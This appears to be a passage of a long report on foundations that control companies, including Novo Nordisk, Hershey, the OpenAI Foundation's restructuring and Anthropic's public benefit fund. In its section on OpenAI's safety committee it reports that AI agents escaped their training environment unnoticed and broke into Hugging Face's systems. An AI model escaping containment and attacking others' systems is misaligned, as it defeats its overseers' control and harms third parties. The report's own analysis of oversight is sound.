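The foundation quickly held someone responsible for poor results, which critics say foundations never do. The weakness is that nobody held the foundation itself responsible. Sørensen had chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings since 2018, so he led the controlling shareholder the whole time the company was losing its lead, and if the directors reacted too slowly, he was also slow to replace them.

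The foundation's board could remove Sørensen as its chair. The Danish Business Authority could do so only if he or the board broke the rules. Other investors own almost 72% of Novo Nordisk but have less than 23% of the votes, so they can only complain or sell their shares.

### What followed in 2026

Some investors did sell. Two of them said in June 2026 that they had wanted the company to buy back its shares, but it had made acquisitions instead, according to Thielst (2026), in *Novo forsøger at genvinde tillid*. One thought Novo Nordisk should give up its own research and concentrate on manufacturing. A foundation that can ignore such demands allows the company to keep spending on research, which is useful if the research succeeds but wastes money if it fails.

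Early in 2026, the company's market value was at its lowest since before American regulators approved Wegovy in June 2021, according to BioSpace. It is hard to blame or credit the new board for much of this, since Doustdar announced his restructuring plan two months before Sørensen took over. *Fyret topchef bakker op om ny kurs* (Schmidt, Vestergaard and Frovst, 2026) reports that the dismissed chief executive appeared at a staff meeting in September 2026 and publicly supported the company's latest changes.

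The sharpest criticism came from Majken Schultz, who chairs another enterprise foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg. She said she would never do what Sørensen did, and that the affair had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction (Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She wants the foundation to tell the company about any "red lines" in advance.

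Such public criticism is valuable because Danish business leaders know the industry well, but they also depend on one another for jobs. In November 2026 the Lundbeck Foundation, which controls the drugmaker Lundbeck, chose Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief as its new chief executive, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). When Green took over at Novo Holdings, he was also on Lundbeck's board. People who may soon want a seat on another foundation's board have a reason to keep their doubts private.

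### One foundation's share of Danish research

Denmark has about six million people, so a foundation this large can influence the whole country's research. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *2025 Year in Review*, DKK 5.7 billion of its 2025 awards went to strengthening Denmark's life sciences, DKK 3.3 billion to human health and DKK 2.8 billion to the green transition. Danish governments aim to spend about 1% of national income on public research, or roughly DKK 30 billion a year. The life science awards come to nearly a fifth of that, although some will be spent over several years and some will pay for things other than research.

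The foundation awarded DKK 3.1 billion, about a quarter of the total, through open competitions for scientists, in which 16% of applications succeeded. It awarded the rest of the money in other ways, which can still include expert review but give outsiders less chance to propose something the foundation had not thought of.

The foundation's influence reaches well beyond diabetes. In 2022 it promised DKK 1.5 billion for a quantum computing programme at the University of Copenhagen. The government published a national quantum strategy the next year and set aside about DKK 1 billion for research. Public money followed private money, as in Reich's model, but the government might have paid for the research anyway, since Copenhagen has been a centre of quantum physics since Niels Bohr's time.

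Grants can also redirect public money without a decision by ministers. A university that accepts a new research centre has to find space, administrators and professors' time for it, and some of those resources would otherwise have gone to other subjects. If the centre trains biologists, Novo Nordisk may later hire them. The foundation is therefore paying for research that Denmark needs and that its own company can use, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each consideration influences its grants.

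### The Hershey Trust and the attorney general

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania controls the chocolate company Hershey and uses the income to run a free boarding school for children from poor families. American tax law treats the trust as an organisation that supports a school, so the limit on business holdings does not apply to it.

In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the company, because more than half of the school's endowment was in its shares. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to oppose the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it in September. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale.

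In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for general market movements, the share price rose by more than 25% when the trustees announced the plan to sell and fell by nearly 12% when they dropped it. They estimated that abandoning the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust.

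These figures don't measure the full effect on society, because a share price doesn't reflect what closing a factory would do to a town. But the attorney general's job in a charity case is to protect the charity's purpose, which here was to care for and educate children. Fisher sided with the town, whose residents could vote for him. Officials at the Danish Business Authority don't run for election, so they are less likely to make this mistake, although Danish voters also have less influence over them.

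### How three legal systems compare

Eldar and Ørberg divide the companies that charities control into two types. Novo Nordisk and Hershey exist to make money for their charities, and the main danger is that too little of it reaches them. Other companies are supposed to do good through the business itself. For example, the Greyston Bakery in New York State hires people without interviews or background checks. Eldar and Ørberg think OpenAI also belonged to this second type before its 2025 restructuring. The main danger with these companies is that they will abandon their social purpose for profit.

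| | Denmark | England and Wales | US private foundation | US public charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a company | Allowed, alongside other investors | Allowed, alongside other investors | Generally only if the foundation owns all of it | Allowed, alongside other investors |
| Money from the company | Reasonable share of profits | Profits, less what the company needs to keep | All net operating income | No fixed duty |
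| Spending by the charity | Income, less reasonable savings | Income, less justified reserves | About 5% of investment assets a year | No minimum |
| Limits on the founder | No family majority on the board without official consent | No general rule | Founder's family may not control both foundation and company | Few limits |
| Main supervisor | Danish Business Authority | Charity Commission | IRS and state attorneys general | IRS and state attorneys general |

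The American exception for wholly owned companies dates from 2018, and its best-known user is the food company Newman's Own. The exception keeps out investors whose aims might differ from the charity's, but it also prevents the company from selling shares to raise money or keeping much profit to invest. Novo Nordisk could not have operated under such a rule. British law is the most flexible for companies with a social purpose, because since 2016 it has explicitly let charities accept lower returns from investments that directly advance their aims.

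Eldar and Ørberg prefer the European and British systems, in which a regulator judges what is reasonable, but they admit that American regulators may not be capable of this. Their evidence that European regulators do it well is fairly thin. It consists largely of individual cases, and the Danish authority checks only a random sample of foundations' annual reports.

Their main proposal is that a charity's board should be independent of anyone who invests in its company. They see little danger in a founder or donor without such a stake. The Gates Foundation's experience with Epstein suggests that they underestimate this danger, because a donor can show bad judgement without any financial motive. Their rule would also have made no difference at Novo Nordisk in 2025, where the outside investors had too few votes to threaten the foundation, and the same man ended up chairing both the charity and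 the company.

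## The OpenAI Foundation and its control of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, and nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and its company have the same chair, but the overlap at OpenAI is almost complete. The OpenAI Foundation is also the largest American charity by estimated assets, nearly all of which are its stake in OpenAI Group.

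### From research charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It aimed to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, would benefit everyone. The founders wrote that the laboratory would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations, and training large AI models soon cost far more than that.

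In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also ran the company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. On paper, the board could put safety before profit, and if AGI proved enormously profitable, most of the money would go to charity.

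### The board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could legally overrule them, but Altman was back within five days.

Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors did not give a full public explanation at the time, which made it harder for anyone to support them. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the Gates Foundation's dealings with Epstein, concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

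The directors' legal control of OpenAI gave them little power in practice, whether or not they were right about Altman. A charity that controls a company can dismiss its managers, but it can't make staff stay or investors keep investing. Any future board that wants to overrule OpenAI's managers will remember what happened to the board that dismissed Altman.

### The plan that the attorneys general resisted

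In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control, become a minority shareholder, and spend its money on health care, education and science. The open letter Not for Private Gain opposed the plan, which the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, were already reviewing. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) responded to one of the critics' petitions and said it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so.

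By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Kathy Jennings, his counterpart in Delaware, for the decision. They may deserve most of the credit, though OpenAI was also defending a lawsuit from Musk over the same plan. This is one of the few cases in which state officials got a large charity to change its plans before any harm was done.

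OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and every shareholder now has ordinary stock.

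### Whether 26% was a fair price

The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this with what the nonprofit gave up: the right to all profits above the caps and, according to 2023 press reports, about 2% of the company.

Which of these is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total, leaving aside the 2% stake. If the company produces $500 billion for its owners, the old claim would have paid the charity nothing, and the new stake pays $130 billion. If it produces $5 trillion, the old claim would have paid $4 trillion, and the new stake pays $1.3 trillion. The two pay the same amount if the company produces about $1.35 trillion.

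The restructuring therefore leaves the charity much richer if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but poorer if AGI produces more wealth than any company has before, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. Outsiders cannot tell how much wealth OpenAI would have to produce for the charity to have been better off under the old terms, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have made the charity's old claim less valuable each year.

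The foundation also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth at least $5 trillion, so the warrant gives back some of the potential gains that the charity lost. How much is unclear, because OpenAI has called the extra equity "significant" but has not published the number of shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could tempt the foundation to favour speed over caution. The payment depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so it rewards eventual size more than speed, but a safety regulator would not normally have a financial stake in either.

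The size of the stake grew while people argued about it:

- In January 2025, press reports put it at about $30 billion, which was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which valuation one used.
- In February, a group led by Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused.
- In September, OpenAI proposed a stake of at least $100 billion, or about a fifth of the company. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the attorneys general to reject it, arguing that OpenAI had plainly functioned as a for-profit business since the 2023 crisis.
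- In October, the foundation got 26%.

Outside pressure probably gained the charity a great deal of money, since it would have been about $100 billion poorer if it had accepted the first reported figure.

OpenAI's best argument is that the foundation's old right to all profits above a very high cap was worth little unless the company could keep raising money. Otherwise, a rival with more computers might earn those profits first. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to reduce a huge investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

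OpenAI's case is weaker on how it settled the price. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice, but nearly all of them were about to join the board of the company on the other side of the deal. Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, but the state's announcement gives no estimate of what the nonprofit's old claim was worth, so the public has to trust that it was valued properly.

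### Why it is a public charity

Some commentators speculated that the restructuring had turned the nonprofit into a private foundation, but Aprill concluded that it still qualifies as a public charity.

The usual test of public support requires a charity to get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. A charity that falls short can still qualify with as little as a tenth if it operates like a public charity in other ways. Support includes gifts, dividends and interest, but not capital gains or the rising value of unsold shares. This makes the test a poor guide to a charity that owns a fast-growing company. OpenAI's nonprofit reported contributions of $5,023,159 in 2023 and $4,433 in 2024, and the billions it gained on paper in 2025 do not count as support.

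The foundation could have more trouble with the public support test once it starts selling shares. If it put $10 billion from sales into bonds that paid 4%, it would earn $400 million a year in interest. To keep public support at a third of the total, it would need about $200 million a year in gifts that count as public, and only a small part of any one donor's gift counts. At the 10% level, it would need about $44 million.

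If the foundation ever lost its public status, the payout requirement and the 20% limit on business holdings would matter most. Its 26% stake alone exceeds the limit, so it would have to sell at least six percentage points, worth some $32 billion at the end of 2025, and more if its directors and their families own shares. The foundation also controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint the directors, the sort of arrangement Congress wanted to stop in 1969.

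If the foundation had to follow private foundation rules, the payout requirement would make it give away much more money, but the limit on holdings would probably end its control of OpenAI. Congress could write a payout rule for very rich public charities without copying the limit on holdings, but it has not done so.

### What 5% would have been

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By 31 December it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). During the year it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations.

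The OpenAI Foundation's grants came to roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. A private foundation that held $167 billion all year would have to distribute about $8.2 billion, or about 200 times as much as the OpenAI Foundation granted.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. No payout rule applied to the foundation, and it had held the stake for only about nine weeks. Its assets averaged around $30 billion over the whole year, and 5% of that is about $1.5 billion. A private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to pay it. It might also have argued that a controlling stake held to keep AI safe directly serves its charitable purpose and should be left out of the calculation, as its offices are.

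The shares were also hard to sell because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange. But current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares in October 2025, so a foundation that wanted to give away a few billion dollars could probably have found buyers.

If OpenAI's shares keep rising, the OpenAI Foundation will have several times as much to give later by holding them, but if they fall, it will have less than if it had sold. The New York Times wrote that the stake had almost certainly gained value in 2026. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing that autumn and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The Foundation depends on one company, as the Ford Foundation once did, but on a larger scale. Selling shares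 would reduce that dependence but also weaken its influence as a shareholder.

### The grants of 2026

On the day of the restructuring, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). He gave no date by which the foundation would spend the money.

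In March 2026 the foundation set a shorter-term target of at least $1 billion over the next year, which would also cover jobs and community programmes. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That $1 billion is at least ten times the total for 2025, although the foundation described its staff as still small in August. At this rate of approval, reaching the $25 billion would take nearly 17 years, and longer if grants for jobs and communities do not count towards it.

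Several of the grants look useful. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for open scientific data. One recipient, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep secret, so that researchers can learn from them. Zuckerberg and Chan's Biohub is also paying for open biological data, so two philanthropies built on technology fortunes are now funding similar ideas about how AI will help medicine.

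OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. Critics had feared that such grants would amount to free advertising, for example by paying for courses that teach people to use ChatGPT. But the grants are unrestricted, which is rare among foundations, and recipients can use any company's AI or none. This answers the critics fairly well, although a nonprofit that hopes for a second grant may still hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

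The conflict is harder to avoid in AI resilience, which includes independent testing of AI models. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor named Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, as head of that programme. Zaremba knows the technology well, but he will decide which outsiders get money to look for faults in his former colleagues' work. Anna Makanju, who leads work with civil society, is a former OpenAI vice president. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, came from an outside grantmaker.

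### What the attorneys general required

California Attorney General Bonta dropped his objections under a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings obtained similar promises for Delaware.

| Clause | What OpenAI promised | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both headquarters stay in California | The boards' legal duties come first |
| 2, 7 | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them; it must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Other shareholders can remove directors too |
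| 3, 4 | The company has the foundation's mission and publishes the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles | Publishing the charter does not make it legally binding |
| 5, 6 | The foundation's directors serve the mission and the public | The law already required this |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Lobbying and other business decisions fall outside the clause |
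| 9–11 | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release; its chair stays off the company's board | The 2024 document that defines its powers is not public |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers | No measurable standard |
| 13 | The company gives the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The foundation's board settles disputes, but most of its members serve both sides |
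| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only the foundation | Leaves a large majority on both boards |
| 15, 16 | Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board judges who is independent |
| 17 | The company reports publicly each year on its mission | No rule on what the report must contain |
| 18 | Foundation directors meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and executives every quarter | The public does not see the meetings |
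| 19, 20 | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of major changes and can hire experts | The charity, not the company, pays for the experts |
| 21 | Directors on both boards have yearly training about their duties | The company's own compliance officer helps to give it |
| 22–28 | The attorney general will not object if OpenAI's information was accurate; a San Francisco court settles disputes | Only the two parties can enforce or end the agreement |

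Clause 8 is the most unusual of these. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when safety or security is at stake.

The company's certificate of incorporation gives shareholders a limited power to remove directors. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes, and shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share votes, opponents of the foundation would need about nine-tenths of the stock the foundation does not own. New share sales could dilute the foundation's stake and make removal easier.

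Clause 1 is an odd way to begin an agreement meant to benefit all of humanity. California's voters elect the attorney general, and they gain from keeping OpenAI's jobs and taxes in the state. The Hershey case showed how an elected official can protect local interests at a charity's expense. Bonta does not seem to have gone that far, but a threat to move to another state would give OpenAI some bargaining power over the official who supervises it.

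### Two directors out of eleven

When the restructuring closed, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director not on the company's board. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only. He led research on aligning AI with human intentions at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's centre for testing advanced AI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

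In California's clause 14, OpenAI promised that "at least one current NFP director" would move to serving the nonprofit alone. If "current" means October 2025, OpenAI has not kept this promise to the letter, because Christiano was not a director when it signed. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and the foundation now has them. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment met the minimum.

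The public probably gained more in substance from Christiano's appointment than from the transfer of an existing director. Few foundations have chosen a director so critical of the source of their wealth. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reported that, on his appointment, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

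He and Kolter still have only two of the eleven votes on the foundation's board. For a majority, they would need the votes of four directors who also owe duties to the company. The other nine directors include Altman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who as head of the Gates Foundation admitted its mistakes over the Common Core. The foundation's main power over the company is to dismiss the company's directors. Most of the people who would have to use that power would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues, though they may well take their duty to the charity seriously.

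### The safety committee and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its leaders, according to OpenAI (2024). He left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair. The committee can now require OpenAI to fix a problem or halt a release even when the company's own risk rules would allow the release.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from the closed environment in which it was training them and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI had not noticed them leave. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which studied severe risks, shortly before. OpenAI later disclosed several other safety incidents.

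The committee's best-known power did not help here because the damage came before any release. But the memorandum also gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, so it was responsible for overseeing the security of training. The incident supports the warning made eight months earlier in Not For Private Gain that a few part-time directors without full-time staff could not oversee a company with thousands of employees. It does not prove that the committee was negligent, since a new kind of failure can surprise a careful supervisor.

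OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen its AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Bonta's office opened an investigation, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta has more grounds for scrutiny than an attorney general usually has in a charity case, because he can examine whether OpenAI kept specific written promises. If he finds that the committee lacked the people or information to do its job, he could press for changes that no outsider could demand.

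The critics also complain that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return. This matters less than it seems, because the binding version of the mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's closing of safety teams is better evidence of whether it has kept to its purpose. So is its handling of a promise in the OpenAI Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI has republished the promise but has not explained when it would apply.

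### The directors' other investments

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out a good deal about its leaders' finances. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes three cases:

- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras.
- OpenAI has discussed buying power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion.
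- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners, while he chairs both of OpenAI's boards.

Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

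Over the years, OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that Altman discloses his investments, follows its conflict-of-interest policy and stays out of decisions about companies he has invested in. He left Helion's board in March 2026. OpenAI also needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and Altman has invested so widely that it would be hard to buy them without dealing with a company he has a stake in. None of this shows that OpenAI paid too much. But an employee who negotiates with a company that the chief executive partly owns knows what the chief executive would like, even if he takes no part in the decision.

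Private foundation status would help less than critics might hope. The ban on self-dealing can cover deals made by a company that a foundation controls, but the other company in the deal generally counts as an insider only if the foundation's insiders own more than 35% of it. Small stakes in a supplier such as Cerebras would not be enough. The rules on public charities concern whether the price was fair. The useful check on most of these contracts is therefore an independent director who sees the terms and has no shares in the supplier.

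### What California did with its health insurers

Californians had seen a nonprofit turn into a business before. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, in 1993 and at first gave nothing to charity in return. State regulators and consumer groups objected that the public had subsidised the insurer for decades through tax exemption. In 1996 the conversion produced two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3 billion between them. The foundations had their own boards and sold their WellPoint shares over the following years.

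Several of OpenAI's critics wanted the foundation to have independent directors and money that did not depend on the company. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI, asked whether the new foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

The precedent is a good one for handling the money, but it fits the mission less well. A health foundation can pay for clinics without controlling an insurer. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make AGI safe and widely beneficial. If it sold its shares, it could only make grants and hope that the company behaved responsibly, so control is worth keeping.

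But the attorneys general could have secured both control and independence by insisting that most of the foundation's directors have no seat on the company's board, much as Danish regulators want some directors who are independent of the founder. A charity that is supposed to restrain a company should sometimes oppose it, though OpenAI would have argued that two boards with different members might fight, as Novo Nordisk's did in 2025.

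### Subpoenas and Musk's lawsuit

While the restructuring was under review, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small AI policy group. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home in August 2025, and that the subpoena covered his private messages about a California AI safety bill as well as about Musk. OpenAI answered that Encode had supported Musk's lawsuit in court, and said it wanted to know whether a competitor was secretly paying its critics.

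That was a fair question to ask about some groups, since Musk runs a rival AI company and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. But the question does not explain a demand for messages about a state bill. Even small charities with nothing to hide have to hire lawyers to answer such demands. This was a strange way for a charity meant to benefit the public to treat people who were asking the public's representatives to intervene.

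Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, saying he had given about $38 million to a nonprofit whose leaders had broken its charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, if he could control it. Bonta declined to join the case. After the restructuring, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

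Musk got further than most donors. Connecticut's highest court would not let the Herzog Foundation sue over its own gift, but a federal judge in California let Musk's main claims go to trial in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem in cases of mission drift. The limit generally runs from when a donor knew, or should have known, about the wrong. OpenAI changed in steps over ten years, and each step looked modest beside the one before. A donor who sues early can show little harm, but waiting until the harm is obvious may mean missing the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most such cases. Bonta has agreed not to object to the restructuring, but only if what OpenAI told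 him was accurate, and the memorandum reserves all his other rights.

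## Anthropic's fund, staff donations and founders' pledges

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI Group now is, but no charity controls it. The company, its staff and its founders have each promised shares to good causes. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the promised shares are worth more than any existing foundation.

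The 20% combines three pools that differ greatly in reliability. Anthropic has already set aside the first, its employees have given part of the second so far, and the founders can cancel the third at any time.

| | Public Benefit Fund | Staff donations and company matches | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of the company, with possible additions of 2% | About half of employees take part | 80% of each founder's shares |
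| Who decides | Anthropic's board, and later four managers | Each employee | Each founder |
| What binds them | Anthropic's own undertakings; it has not published the fund's rules | A completed gift is final | Nothing legally enforceable |
| When money can move | No timetable | Mostly from spring 2027, with no deadline | Partly from about May 2027 and fully by that November, with no deadline |

### Who runs the fund

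The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is an LLC that Anthropic owns outright. The company gave it 846,840,960 shares, according to Anthropic's final prospectus as cited in 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026). The shares carry no votes while the fund holds them. They generally become ordinary voting shares when the fund sells them or gives them to someone unconnected with the company.

When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it did not say who would run it. The prospectus partly answered that a month later, stating that the board will decide on payments until it approves rules for the fund, and then four managers will take over. The first four are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Jack Clark, another founder; and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.

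Anthropic said it would explain the rules in the coming months. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), it had not announced a timetable for payouts by 23 November. Outsiders know the managers' names, but not whether anyone can dismiss them or what happens if they want to fund an organisation one of them is close to. Shah's experience of health care in poor countries should be useful, but the founders hold three of the four places.

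### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose an LLC over a charity for flexibility. The fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The announcement's main example is workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic had already promised to spend $200 million on that problem.

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. An American charity can send cash to people in poverty, as the nonprofit GiveDirectly does. It would have trouble paying every translator or programmer whose income had fallen, because many would not be poor enough to count as a charitable cause. An LLC can pay whomever it likes. Anthropic also gets no tax deduction for moving shares into a company it owns, so taxpayers have not yet subsidised the fund.

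Because of this flexibility, hardly anyone outside Anthropic can hold the fund to its purpose. A private foundation with $70 billion of investments would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year and publish every grant. The fund has no minimum payout, and Anthropic's accounts will probably show the fund's total spending without naming the recipients. An attorney general would also struggle to treat the shares as charitable property, because they still belong to a business.

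Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which many early employees presumably own. But courts usually defer to directors who were properly informed and had no conflict of interest, and the people the fund is supposed to help cannot sue.

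If the founders had helped to run a private foundation, their votes at Anthropic would probably have counted towards the 20% limit on business holdings, and the foundation would have had to sell most of its stake within a few years. Anthropic could have avoided that rule by giving the shares to an independent public charity, as Blue Cross of California eventually did with its two health foundations, but it would have lost control of the money.

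### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic has one unusual check on its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee in January 2026. The trustees thus choose new trustees, as most foundation boards choose their own members.

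While the board controls the fund, the trust has indirect power over it, because the trustees could replace directors who wasted the money. That power will matter less once the four managers take over, unless the unpublished rules preserve it. Shah also chairs the trust, so he would be poorly placed to lead its response to a bad grant he had agreed to as a manager of the fund. Anthropic has not described any role for the trust in the staff donations or the founders' pledge.

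The trust is also less secure than its formal powers suggest. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the seven founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Still, the trustees have no stock to lose if they oppose the founders, and unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they don't sit on the board they supervise.

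### A share price that moves by billions

At the $83 offer price, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth $70.3 billion. The founders own about 1.69 billion shares, so the 80% they pledged is about 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion. The staff pool is harder to value. Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged stock worth $23 billion at about $95 a share, and that the company's matches would add $53 billion. Together, these figures imply about 800 million shares.

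| Date and share price | Fund | Staff and matches | Founders' pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion | $249 billion |
| Close on 19 November, $97.17 | $82 billion | $78 billion | $131 billion | $291 billion |
| Close on 23 November, $87.64 | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion | $263 billion |
| Low in the following days, $73.85 | $63 billion | $59 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
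| Close on 4 December, about $126 | $107 billion | $101 billion | $170 billion | $378 billion |

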